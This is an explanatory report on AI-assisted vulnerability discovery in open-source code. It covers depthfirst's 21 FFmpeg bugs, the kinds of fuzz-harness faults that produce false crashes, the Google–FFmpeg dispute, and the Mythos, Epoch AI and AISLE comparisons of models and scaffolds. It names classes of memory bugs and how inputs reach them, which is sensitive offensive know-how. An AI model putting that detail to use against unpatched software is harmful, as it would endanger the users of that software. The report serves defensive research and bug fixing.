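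### The 21 bugs depthfirst found in FFmpeg

In June 2026, the security company depthfirst published *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. The company's agent searched FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of C after Google and Anthropic had searched them with their own models. Google's Big Sleep team had already reported 13 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg.

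The agent first maps where an outsider's data can enter FFmpeg, such as through file parsers and network protocols. It then follows the data through the code from each entry point, with several copies of the agent examining different suspected bugs in parallel. For each suspected bug, it checks whether an attacker controls the relevant value and whether the program can reach the faulty line. It then has to produce an input that triggers the bug. If necessary, it looks for a suitable fuzz harness or writes one. Here the harness tests a suspected bug, so it doesn't have to lead a fuzzer to one.

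Nine of the bugs appear to have CVE identifiers, running from CVE-2026-39210 to CVE-2026-39218, and the security vendor Penligent lists a separate bug for each. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* also counts nine, plus 12 that had only depthfirst's internal numbers at the time, for a total of 21. Depthfirst's text gives the number with CVE identifiers as eight, which is probably a mistake. FFmpeg's developers have fixed all 21 bugs.

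Penligent gives the component and the kind of error for 17 of the bugs. The fullest list of the bugs' ages is in *FFmpeg just got 21 zero days for 1k* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance that takes its dates from depthfirst. Penligent and Daily Security Review confirm the oldest date. The table lists the 11 bugs for which both the kind of error and the year are available.

| Part of FFmpeg | Kind of error | Year of the faulty code |
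|---|---|---|
| Service description table (channel information in TV broadcasts) | Stack buffer overflow | 2003 |
| MPEG-4 audio received over RTP, a protocol for live media | Heap buffer overflow | 2005 |
| Demuxer for MPEG transport streams (the broadcast format) | Heap buffer overflow | 2010 |
| SDP parser (text that describes a live stream) | Read before the start of a buffer | 2010 |
| swscale, which resizes and converts pictures | Integer overflow | 2010 |
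| LATM audio received over RTP | Integer overflow | 2010 |
| JPEG video received over RTP | Stack buffer overflow | 2012 |
| Client for RTMP, a streaming protocol | Heap buffer overflow | 2012 |
| Server for RTSP, which controls live streams | Heap buffer overflow | 2021 |
| VP9 video decoder | Heap buffer overflow | 2025 |
| Preset files with command-line options | Stack buffer overflow | 2025 |

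The other six bugs in Penligent's list are all errors at the edges of heap buffers. They are in a seek function for CAF audio files, the demuxer for DASH streaming playlists, the code that receives AV1 video over RTP, two pieces of code that write raw video and image files, and a function called `update_mb_info`.

Most of the 21 bugs come from simple mistakes, which can be found without the kind of understanding that the CGIF and H.264 bugs required. Some functions never check a length. Others subtract 4 from a size without checking that the size is at least 4. If the size is 2 and the program uses unsigned 32-bit numbers, the result is 4,294,967,294, so a later check that enough data remains will pass. In another case, a search function returns −1 when it finds nothing, and the calling code uses the −1 as an array index.

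### What an input has to do to reach each bug

A missing harness explains why fuzzers missed most of depthfirst's bugs at least as well as the blog post's explanation does. The post says fuzzers weren't going to find the oldest bugs because they struggle with code that builds up its state over many frames of a long stream. That is true of some media code, but the simplicity of these mistakes makes the post's view hard to accept. Nobody has tested this by fuzzing the old version of FFmpeg with new harnesses, as SRLabs did for libwebp, so the causes of the bugs are the only evidence.

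Seven of the 17 bugs in Penligent's list are in code that communicates over a network: the four RTP formats, the SDP parser, the RTMP client and the RTSP server. A harness that passes a file to a demuxer, or compressed data to a decoder, never calls this code. A fuzzer can reach it only through a harness that cuts the input into packets and passes them to the receiving function as if they came from a server. Language models can write such harnesses without much trouble.

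The error in the AV1 code is a good candidate for such a harness. RTP carries AV1 video in units, and the receiving code should discard one type, which only marks a boundary. FFmpeg's code skipped these units but still moved its write position forward without enlarging the buffer, so it wrote the next unit in the wrong place. The boundary marker has its own branch in the code, so coverage feedback would help a fuzzer reach it.

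Some of the other bugs need a harness that tests a different stage of processing. The CAF bug occurs only when a program seeks to another position in the file, as the VPK crash of 2021 did, so a harness that reads every file from start to finish can't find it. The two bugs in code that writes raw video and images need a harness that tests output, and the swscale bug needs one that varies the picture size. A bug in the preset file parser needs a harness that supplies presets, and it matters only where an attacker can influence them.

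Triggering the broadcast table, OpenSC and Ghostscript bugs takes input that is well formed to some depth, so a fuzzer needs a generator like the one Morales wrote for MP4. For the broadcast table, a program that wrote valid transport streams and varied the lengths inside them seems quite likely to have exposed an unchecked length. OpenSC needs a simulated card that returns plausible responses until the last one.

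Ghostscript is harder to fuzz because PostScript is a programming language, and a useful generator would have to write programs that define and use unusual fonts. Claude's approach probably took less work, because somebody had already found and recorded the same mistake.

The CGIF and H.264 bugs appear only when an input contains a great deal of something that is harmless in small amounts, and coverage feedback does almost nothing to steer a fuzzer toward adding more. AFL records roughly how often each branch runs, but its highest category is 128 times or more, so it can barely distinguish a frame with 200 slices from one with 60,000. Mutation doesn't help much either. Fuzzers often put extreme values into number fields, but the file has no field for the number of slices. The decoder counts them, so the fuzzer would have to add tens of thousands of slices that the decoder accepts.

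Of the two bugs, the one in CGIF is much easier for a fuzzer to find. A harness can use the fuzzer's bytes directly as pixels, and LZW handles random bytes badly because they contain very little repetition. The picture only has to be large enough to fill the LZW table. Fuzzers favour short inputs because short inputs run faster, which may be why nobody had found the bug. A harness that sometimes tried much larger pictures could plausibly have found it.

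To find the H.264 bug by fuzzing, somebody would have to write a generator that makes valid frames with an extreme number of slices. A cautious tester might do this while trying extreme counts of everything the format allows. But in practice the idea of testing around 65,535 slices would come from noticing that the table has 16-bit entries, which is already most of the work of finding the bug. Among these bugs, this is the clearest case where reading the code had an advantage that a better harness wouldn't have removed.

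The VP9 bug stands out because it is in a mainstream decoder that takes ordinary compressed data, the easiest sort of code to write a harness for. According to the blog post, fuzzers should catch such recent mistakes quickly, but this one had been in FFmpeg since 2025 and depthfirst still found it before fuzzers did. Neither Penligent nor the blog post explains why, and the reason could be anything from a size limit in a harness to bad luck.

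Most fuzzing setups can't reach some code because of the hardware it runs on. In the summer of 2026, the security company AISLE reported 21 FFmpeg bugs, separate from the 21 that depthfirst reported. Six have CVEs, and FFmpeg's developers have fixed those. Two of the six are in code that passes video decoding to a graphics processor. One is a stack buffer overflow in the HEVC decoder that uses Vulkan, a programming interface for graphics hardware. The other is a double free in the code for Nvidia's video decoding chips. When the chip runs out of space for decoded pictures, an error handler frees a piece of memory, and the function that called the handler then frees it again.

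Servers that fuzz open-source software don't usually have graphics processors, so a harness for this code would also need a simulated one that can be made to run out of space. A model can read the error handler without a processor, although confirming the bug still requires a real or simulated one. AISLE doesn't describe how it confirmed these two bugs. It used several models to analyze the code, and it argues that a good system around small models matters more than having the largest model.

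## When a crash counts as a vulnerability

Whether a fuzzer or a model finds a bug, the library's developers usually receive a crash and an input that causes it. The crash is a new vulnerability only if the fault is in the library rather than the harness, an outsider can get such an input to the faulty code, the error lets the outsider do real harm, and the bug was not already known. However, a known bug that nobody has fixed is just as dangerous.

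### When the harness is at fault

A harness is also a C program and can have bugs of its own. AddressSanitizer checks the harness and the library together, and a mistake in the harness often causes an illegal access later, inside the library. The crash report then names a library function and looks just like the report of a bug in the library.

Calling functions in the wrong order is a common cause of misleading crashes. If a harness releases a decoder and then tries to get another picture from it, the decoder reads freed memory, and AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free in the library. Missing set-up can be just as misleading. When libpng finds that a file is damaged, it normally jumps back to a point that the calling program has marked in advance. If the harness hasn't marked one, libpng ends the process, so the fuzzer repeatedly records crashes on damaged files.

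A harness can also get lengths wrong, for example by telling the library that a 40-byte buffer holds 1,000 bytes. A subtler version of this mistake is passing the fuzzer's raw data to the library as text. C marks the end of text with a zero byte, which this data usually lacks, so the library reads past the end of the buffer. Some harnesses also keep data from one input to the next. A crash may then depend on earlier inputs that the fuzzer didn't save, so nobody can replay it.

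*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* collects figures for earlier harness generators. Misuse of the library caused about 94% of the 7,291 crashes from NEXZZER, which doesn't use a language model, and 84% of the 199 from CKGFuzzer, which does. The researchers also asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects whether they would collaborate on AI-written harnesses. No reply came from 58% of them, and some of those who replied refused outright. They mainly worried about trust, because they had received convincing reports from earlier tools of bugs that turned out to be in the harness.

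Sometimes it is hard to say whether the library or the harness is at fault for a crash. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes similar cases in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had reported five "confirmed" security problems in curl. The project's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. It rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings. Curl's developers expect callers to follow the documentation, so by their standard a crash is the harness's fault if the harness caused it by violating the documentation, though one could argue that a function that is easy to misuse is badly designed.

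### Four rules for a harness

The Four Principles paper, from May 2026, describes QuartetFuzz, a system that tries to catch faulty harnesses before fuzzing starts. It uses Claude models to write harnesses and requires each harness to follow four rules.

Logic correctness requires that the harness's own code add no faults. To define this, the researchers imagine taking the exact library calls that the harness made for each input and replaying them in a fresh process without the harness. If none of the replays crashes, the harness must not crash either, so a crash that happens only with the harness's code counts as a fault in the harness.

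API protocol compliance means that the harness calls library functions in an order they allow. Each function has conditions on what must happen before and after it, and a harness that breaks them is noncompliant even if nothing crashes.

Security boundary respect requires that every crash also be possible through the library's public functions. Suppose an internal function takes a byte count and copies that many bytes, and the public function that calls it rejects any count above 1,000. A harness that calls the internal function directly with 5,000 will crash it, but no program that uses the library properly could cause that crash.

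Entry point adequacy requires that the function the harness calls leads to the code the harness is meant to test, and that this code does something risky with memory. QuartetFuzz measures this with a danger score. It counts the risky operations in each function the entry point can reach, divides each count by the number of calls needed to reach that function, and adds the results. A function with 12 risky operations three calls away adds 4 to the score.

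The researchers acknowledge that no program can check these definitions exactly, so QuartetFuzz approximates them. One AI agent chooses features of the library, such as decoding a PNG image, and ranks them mainly by danger score. Another reads the headers, existing callers and tests, then records the conditions for each function and the file and line that support each condition. A third agent writes the harness, picks the mistakes that the harness seems most likely to contain, and writes an input to expose each one. The system runs those inputs in a debugger to see whether they reach the library function, runs them under AddressSanitizer, and then fuzzes the harness for ten minutes.

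In a test on 100 functions that already had good human-written harnesses, 96 of QuartetFuzz's harnesses compiled and covered some of the library's code. Without the attacks, the number fell to 84, because 12 harnesses ran without trouble but never reached their target. Without the written conditions, it fell to 83.

The researchers then ran QuartetFuzz on 23 projects, with five harnesses for each. The harnesses produced 81 crashes. The system attributed 44 of them to the harness, even though the agent had written every harness with the rules in mind. However, some of the crashes came from inputs designed to break the harness. The system reported the other 37 crashes. The researchers also gave better sample inputs to 14 harnesses that had found nothing, which led to five more reports.

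Of the 42 reports, developers have fixed 20, confirmed nine and rejected two. The other 11 were still waiting for an answer. The paper gives a false positive rate of 4.8%, or two out of 42, but the rate is 6.5% among the 31 reports that developers had judged. If they rejected all 11 remaining reports, which seems unlikely, it would be 31%. The paper compares its 4.8% with NEXZZER's 94%, but NEXZZER's figure counts every crash, including those the tool filtered out. Counted that way, QuartetFuzz's rate would be at least 54%. Some of the reports, including those on simdutf and ImageMagick, also seem to be in FuzzingBrain's list of 62 vulnerabilities, so the two totals overlap.

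People make the same mistakes when they write harnesses. The researchers had the system check 586 harnesses that developers had written for 70 OSS-Fuzz projects, and it found 53 faults. Developers confirmed 45 and fixed 35. Fourteen of the 53 faults had been causing false crashes, and eight of those were in the image software libpng, Little-CMS and gdk-pixbuf, which loads pictures for the GNOME desktop.

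A faulty harness can also hide a bug. One harness for OpenSSL made its calls in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected the order, the fuzzer found an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's code for the DES cipher for more than 25 years, and OpenSSL's developers fixed it. A harness for HarfBuzz, a text layout library, passed the memory address of the fuzzer's data instead of the data itself. A one-character fix increased coverage 29-fold.

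The researchers withdrew another report, in which they had proposed adding null-pointer checks before calls to two clean-up functions in a harness for elfutils, a set of tools for compiled programs. A maintainer pointed out that both functions already handle null pointers. The report caused no alarm because it was about a harness and not the library. In the curl report the model had treated documented limits as faults, whereas here it assumed a limit that didn't exist.

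### What AddressSanitizer can settle

An AddressSanitizer report of an illegal access, such as a four-byte read just past the end of a buffer, is nearly conclusive evidence that the access happened. The tool puts forbidden strips of memory around each buffer, keeps freed memory out of use for a while, and checks every access against a map of what the program may touch.

An AddressSanitizer report doesn't show whether an attacker can control the length that caused an overrun. It also doesn't show what would be next to the buffer in an ordinary build, which lacks the forbidden strips of memory that AddressSanitizer adds. The bytes past the end of the buffer could be unused padding or part of a password. For example, AddressSanitizer confirmed the 16-year-old H.264 bug in FFmpeg, but Anthropic had to work out separately that it was probably not critical.

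Other kinds of tests can also report problems that may not count as vulnerabilities. Over a weekend in early 2026, a computer scientist with little experience finding vulnerabilities had Claude look for them in programs that come with an ordinary computer. Claude found nothing meaningful in the image parsers. It reported that one program's option for naming the output file could overwrite an existing file, which is what such an option normally does. It also found a flaw in a program whose manual already warned users to treat it as untrusted.

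Claude seemed to do better on `htmltree`, a script whose source code it could read. It devised an attack and showed by testing that it worked. But the attack depended on control of a setting that tells Perl where to look for code, and anyone who can change that setting can already run their own code. A later attack also worked, but Claude had assumed that one of the script's options was a security control. According to the manual, the option only tests whether a name refers to a plain file.

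Both tests showed that the script behaved as Claude described, but not that it was supposed to prevent that behavior. One weekend without a specialized scaffold or the image parsers' source code is a weak test of what models can find. Anthropic and depthfirst have since prepared much more and found real bugs in media code. Still, more testing wouldn't have corrected Claude's misunderstanding of what `htmltree` guarantees.

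### Reach, harm and novelty

A crash can pass all four of QuartetFuzz's rules and still be out of an attacker's reach. QuartetFuzz found a bug in ICU, a library for handling text in many languages. ICU uses sets of rules to convert text from one script to another. If it stopped early while reading one of these rules, its clean-up code tried to free memory through pointers that had never been set. The developers have fixed the bug, which the QuartetFuzz researchers rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

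The harness passes text to a public function, so the crash is possible in a real program. But a program is exposed only if it accepts conversion rules from untrusted sources. Most programs probably use the rules that come with ICU and let outsiders supply only the text. ICU's developers have good reason to fix the bug because they can't know what every program does, but a severity score of 7.5 is probably too high for most of ICU's users.

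The harm a crash can do is just as hard to rate without knowing which program it affects. A null-pointer error normally only ends the program. The researchers found one in libwebp's code for assembling WebP files and gave it a severity score of 7.5, but they gave 5.5 to one in ImageMagick, both now fixed. In an image viewer, the user can just reopen the program after such a crash, so it is only a nuisance. On a server that converts everyone's uploads, an attacker could keep sending the same file and stop the service for all users.

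Developers therefore get many reports that are correct but unimportant. Stenberg wrote that 41 of the 45 AI findings in another set identified real problems in curl, but no user had ever run into them and he described their severity as trivial.

Whether a bug is new depends partly on what counts as one bug. The division by zero in FFmpeg's VPK demuxer could be one bug or several, depending on whether the demuxer or the code that resets its value is at fault. Crash reports can't settle this, because one mistake in a shared function can produce a different call stack for each path that reaches it.

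Duplicate reports are becoming more common because people run the same tools on the same code. Stenberg lists them among curl's problems in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He describes the newer reports as technically correct but "often wrong about security". Each one takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Once the team has confirmed a bug, fixing it is usually quick.

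His slides also quote an estimate by the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Just reviewing them, at half an hour each, would take an engineer 1,780 hours, which Contrast Security priced at $128,000.

### The dispute over a 1995 game

In early August 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including FFmpeg. Google's public records show that it reported some to FFmpeg in mid-August and September, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Most were of low or medium severity, and Google didn't supply patches.

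One report was about a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format LucasArts used in its games. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers fixed it and announced the patch on 30 October, saying that FFmpeg aims to play every video file ever made. They also called the report "CVE slop".

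FFmpeg's developers complained mainly about who has to fix the bugs. They wrote that they take security very seriously, but asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to use AI to look for holes in a hobby project and then expect volunteers to fix them. Nearly all of FFmpeg's developers are volunteers, while Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube.

Google had explained its policy that July, before the dispute. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, argued that users remain exposed until they install a fix, and that some of the delay comes before the fix reaches the makers of their devices and apps. Google would therefore announce that it had reported a vulnerability within about a week of doing so, giving the project, the product and the dates but no technical details. Developers still have 90 days before Google publishes the bug itself. If they release a fix in time, Google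 normally publishes the details 30 days later. In an earlier version of its rules, Google Project Zero (2019) said it expected developers to release a patch within the 90 days. The rules apply to volunteer projects and companies alike.

An attacker can choose which format FFmpeg decodes because FFmpeg, like Apple's ImageIO, can recognize a format from a file's contents. The bug can therefore matter even if few people play such files, contrary to what FFmpeg's remark about the game suggests. According to the public record of one bug in the Smush decoder, reproduced in GCVE (2025), FFmpeg could trigger it just by checking whether a file was in this format. The decoder kept using memory it had already released and could write four bytes into it, which might corrupt the program's records of its memory. Big Sleep found the bug, and FFmpeg 8.0 fixed it.

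OSV's *CVE-2025-59730* (2025) describes another bug in the same decoder. FFmpeg allocated a buffer to match a frame's stated size but didn't stop larger decoded data from running past the end. The bug's severity score is 5.7, or medium. It isn't clear which of the decoder's bugs FFmpeg's developers were complaining about, but TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* also describes the disputed bug as medium-impact. Both this bug and the previous one could affect people who have never heard of the game, so "slop" is an unfair description of the findings.

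The complaint about labour is stronger. Google could afford to write a patch for every bug it reports, and a volunteer who spends an evening on the Smush decoder has less time for more dangerous parts of FFmpeg. FFmpeg had already had to deal with bugs that Google found by fuzzing before 2014, but by 2025 Google's reports came with a public deadline.

Google's OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches to some of its reports, which is close to what FFmpeg wanted, although the dispute may not have been the reason. Google has also faced a similar problem itself. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its reward programme for open-source software because invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). FFmpeg's case differed in that its developers had received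 a report of a real bug.

### The 372 reports on radare2

A patch helps only if it is correct. The main maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, has tested a large number of patches and describes the experience in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, most of which he or she maintains as a hobby.

In October 2026, Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects with its models and sends the results privately to the maintainers. The service is a scaffold rather than a fuzz harness. It builds the project with AddressSanitizer, runs it, and prepares an input that demonstrates each bug. One maintainer signed up as soon as it was announced and about two weeks later received 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the bug and a proposed patch. The maintainer could test every report and found no false positives.

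The maintainer had fuzzed radare2 for years and fixed all the bugs that a similar OpenAI service found earlier in 2026. The reports covered much more than memory errors, including ways for a hostile file to run commands.

The patches were less reliable. Many fixed the symptom but not the cause, ignored design decisions that affected the fix, or left similar bugs in nearby code. Similarly, NASA used some of Doyensec's patches for CFITSIO unchanged and replaced others. The radare2 maintainer, whose employer allowed two weeks for work on the project, fixed about 200 of the bugs in four days with the help of AI coding tools. Investigating one report could reveal four more bugs, and the list eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a redesign.

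The results for radare2 and curl, where only one of five "confirmed" findings was a vulnerability, differ partly because the two maintainers counted different things. Stenberg's team asked whether each finding was a security problem. For radare2, "no false positives" seems to mean that every bug was real, and the maintainer still had to decide which ones to fix first. People also use radare2 to examine malicious programs, so it routinely opens hostile files. An attacker is therefore much more likely to be able to trigger a bug in one of its parsers than a bug in a curl function that only a careless programmer would misuse.

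## How much is owed to the harness and how much to the model

Announcements of old bugs often credit the model on the grounds that engineers had fuzzed the code for years, a run with AI assistance then found bugs in it, and nothing else had changed.

The argument works only if four other things stayed the same: the fuzz harness and the sample files the fuzzer starts from; the scaffold around the model; the computing power, whether processor time for a fuzzer or fees for a model; and the people who choose the target, set the rules and check the results.

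When engineers are said to have fuzzed code for years, they have often fuzzed the project but not the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz fuzzed GStreamer for seven years, but its harnesses reached only about a fifth of the code. If someone finds a bug in the rest, a new harness may fully explain the discovery, whether a person or a model wrote it.

It may also be unclear what to credit to the AI-assisted run. In Doyensec's CFITSIO campaign, GPT-5-Codex wrote the harness, but AFL++ produced every crashing input. The division by zero in FFmpeg's VPK demuxer was already public when the AI-written fuzzer reached it.

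It is hard to find a published search of a media library that changed only one factor. When depthfirst searched FFmpeg, it used its own scaffold, current models, harnesses that its agent found or wrote, and a fresh budget. Its engineers had also deliberately picked FFmpeg as a hard test.

### An invented example

Credit can be hard to divide between the harness and the model even if nothing else changes. Suppose a team fuzzes an image library with a harness, and a language model writes the sample files. The team then gets a better harness and a better model, and tries all four combinations of old and new.

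| Bugs found | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 2 | 5 |
| New harness | 6 | 14 |

Changing both the harness and the model raises the number of bugs found from 2 to 14. The split of the 12 extra bugs depends on which change is counted first. Changing only the harness raises the total from 2 to 6, so counting it first credits 4 bugs to the harness and the other 8 to the model. Changing only the model raises the total from 2 to 5, so counting it first credits 3 bugs to the model and the other 9 to the harness.

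Finding five of the bugs requires both the new harness and the new model. Perhaps the new harness calls a decoder that the old one never called, but the decoder rejects the old model's files at an early check. The new model's files pass that check, but the old harness doesn't send them to the decoder.

Averaging the two orders gives the harness 6.5 bugs and the model 5.5, a split game theorists call the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do next, because a team would gain 4 bugs from a new harness if it had the old model and 9 if it already had the new one.

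The example needs four runs because it has two factors with two settings each. Five such factors would need 32 runs. Most announcements describe only one run, in which every factor is new, and leave readers to compare it with the previous years of fuzzing.

### Swapping the model and the scaffold

One published experiment is designed like the invented one, except that it counts working harnesses instead of bugs and changes the scaffold instead of the harness. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* tested four models on 65 C functions and 178 C++ functions. Each model wrote harnesses once with only error messages to help it, and once inside the HarnessAgent scaffold, which has tools for looking up definitions and examples. The table gives the percentage of functions for which the first attempt produced a working harness.

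| Model | C, errors only | C, HarnessAgent | C++, errors only | C++, HarnessAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 63 | 42 | 65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46 | 72 | 39 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37 | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40 | 49 | 35 | 51 |

With error messages alone, Qwen3-Coder succeeded on 24 of the 65 C functions. Switching only the model to GPT-5 mini raised this to 30, as did changing only the scaffold. Changing both raised it to 47. Whichever change is made first therefore adds 6 harnesses, and the second adds 17.

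With only error messages, GPT-5 mini succeeded on 70 C++ functions and Qwen on 72. Inside HarnessAgent, GPT-5 mini succeeded on 108 and Qwen on 86, so GPT-5 mini's advantage appeared only there.

The scaffold made the choice of model matter more. On C functions, the gap between the best and worst models was 9 percentage points without the scaffold and 26 with it. The researchers concluded that skill in using tools matters more for this work than what a model learned in training.

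HarnessAgent was also tested with parts removed one at a time to measure what each contributes. Over three attempts per C++ function, the whole scaffold raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by 26 points. Removing the tool that finds header files lowered the rate by 21 points, and removing each of the other three look-up tools lowered it by 9, 7 and 6. These losses add up to about 43 points, far more than the scaffold's entire gain, because they overlap. A harness that needs both a header and a definition fails if either tool is missing, so it counts toward both losses.

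HarnessAgent also used more computing power. It sent the model about 65 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), compared with 5 million without the scaffold, and cost $36 instead of $14. The extra computation could explain some of its advantage, but extra attempts didn't close the gap. Three attempts per C function with error messages alone succeeded 60% of the time, while a single attempt with HarnessAgent succeeded 72% of the time.

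These results don't measure bugs found. The researchers did count bugs in their hour-long fuzzing runs on 11 libraries, but they used the same model for every run, so the counts can't show whether a better model would have found more.

### Different models at the same entry points

Anthropic has come closer to isolating the model's effect on crashes. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of about 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over what the program does next (tier 5).

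Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 together, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

Mythos Preview's 595 crashes cover tiers 1 and 2, while the earlier models' 150 to 175 cover only tier 1. Each run is counted only at its worst crash, so the tiers can be added, and the earlier models' total for both is 250 to 275. Mythos Preview therefore got a little over twice as many of these crashes, from about 8.5% of its runs. The difference is much too large to be luck, even with one run per entry point. At the top tier, Mythos Preview had ten crashes and the earlier models had none.

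Every model had the same targets and presumably the same scaffold, but they may not have used the same amount of computing power. A stronger model can work longer in a single run before it gives up, and Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of each model's runs. They also count crashes rather than distinct new bugs, and one fault in shared code can crash a program from several entry points.

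*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes results for a later version of the test from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Opus 4.8 61.5%. In April, Mythos Preview had crashed fewer than one in ten entry points, so Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or the way it counts. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus was also smaller, but the later test compared it with Opus 4.8 rather than the older Opus 4.6.

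Later models continued the trend. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on the OSS-Fuzz test and most of its other security tests. It seems safe to say that a better model finds more crashes when everything else is the same, but how many more depends heavily on the test.

### What Epoch AI could and couldn't separate

Anthropic runs its own tests in a laboratory. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether Mythos Preview had made a difference outside the laboratory. It considered finding vulnerabilities separately from building attacks that use them. For building attacks, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

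The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Anthropic had given selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending on the search rose at the same time as the model improved. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had paid for as many runs. It found no benchmark that could settle the question, because models already score close to the maximum on the public tests.

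The project closest to a control is curl. Its developers had already used several AI scanners, and they accepted only one of Mythos's five reports as a vulnerability. The earlier search with good tools had apparently left little for the new model to find, which fits the idea that the surge in other projects came partly from searching code that nobody had searched this way before.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which bugs matter. Both help maintainers, but neither means that it finds bugs other models can't.

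### Can small models find the same bugs?

If a small, cheap model can find the same bug as a large one, the large one deserves less of the credit. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small models could do this with two bugs that Anthropic had publicized. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a bug-finding system that works with many models.

One bug was a buffer overflow in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network. The other was the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's network code, which depends on three small faults combining, including an overflow when comparing two numbers. Developers have fixed both. Fort gave each model only the faulty function and some context about where its data comes from, and asked it once, without tools, to assess the function.

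All eight models found the FreeBSD overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, very few by current standards. The OpenBSD bug was harder. One small model produced the full explanation, another came close, and a third model classified the code as robust.

After publication, a reader noticed that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 18 runs. This weakens the first result considerably, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would get a perfect score on the faulty function.

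Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the other part of the job, finding the right function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole source file and ran each eight times per bug. No run gave a fully correct answer. The faulty function was the main finding in only 3 of 80 runs, and in most of the others the model settled on a different function. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug all eight times.

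The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. All three large commercial models then recognized the FreeBSD bug in every run. The models still rarely named all three faults behind the OpenBSD bug, and DeepSeek R1 once described them but concluded that the code was safe.

The two tests suggest that choosing which code to read is a large part of the work. In Fort's test, a person who already knew the answer chose the code. In a real search, the scaffold has to choose it, or the model has to with the scaffold's help. Semgrep found that conventional software could pick out promising functions and improve the results. Neither test closely resembles Anthropic's search, because Anthropic's model could run the program to check suspected bugs.

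AISLE responded by letting small models search without being told where to look. According to its *System Over Model*, a simple scanner built on them went through entire codebases and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The company argues that many cheap runs can make up for a less capable model. The best test of that claim would be the number of false alarms per confirmed bug, because someone has to read every alarm.

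AISLE also built a benchmark from 95 published vulnerabilities that AI systems had found in eight projects. AISLE reports that small models found more than five times as many as conventional code scanners did. But the benchmark contains only bugs that some AI had already found, which favours models over scanners. It also doesn't compare the small models with large ones.

Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested the H.264 bug in FFmpeg. The closest thing to a test was an attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, which had to be pointed to the H.264 functions.

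### A search of FFmpeg for a tenth of the price

depthfirst makes the strongest claim for the scaffold in media code. Its agent found 21 FFmpeg bugs for about $1,000, and Anthropic had spent about $10,000 on its own search. Depthfirst didn't have access to Mythos Preview, so it had to use models that anyone could buy. On this account, a specialized scaffold around weaker models did better for a tenth of the money.

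The comparison is uncontrolled because the two companies used different models and scaffolds and searched FFmpeg at different stages of its repair. Depthfirst searched after others had removed some bugs, which made its task harder, but it also knew from the start that FFmpeg still had bugs to find. Anthropic hasn't published a total for its search, so the cost per bug can't be compared. The sums probably also leave out staff time.

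A controlled comparison would run depthfirst's models and Mythos Preview in both Anthropic's scaffold and depthfirst's, on the same version of FFmpeg and with the same budget. Without that, the tenfold difference could come from the scaffold, from cheaper models, or from depthfirst stopping earlier.

A cost per bug is also easy to misread. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50. But it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed.

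Ordinary harnesses never call the network code that contains the depthfirst bugs, so the cost of finding those bugs is better compared with the cost of writing a few RTP harnesses and running them for a week.

AISLE also credits its system for the bugs it found in FFmpeg, and argues that the skill lies in matching each model to the tasks it does well. These companies sell scaffolds, so they have an interest in that conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in crediting its models.

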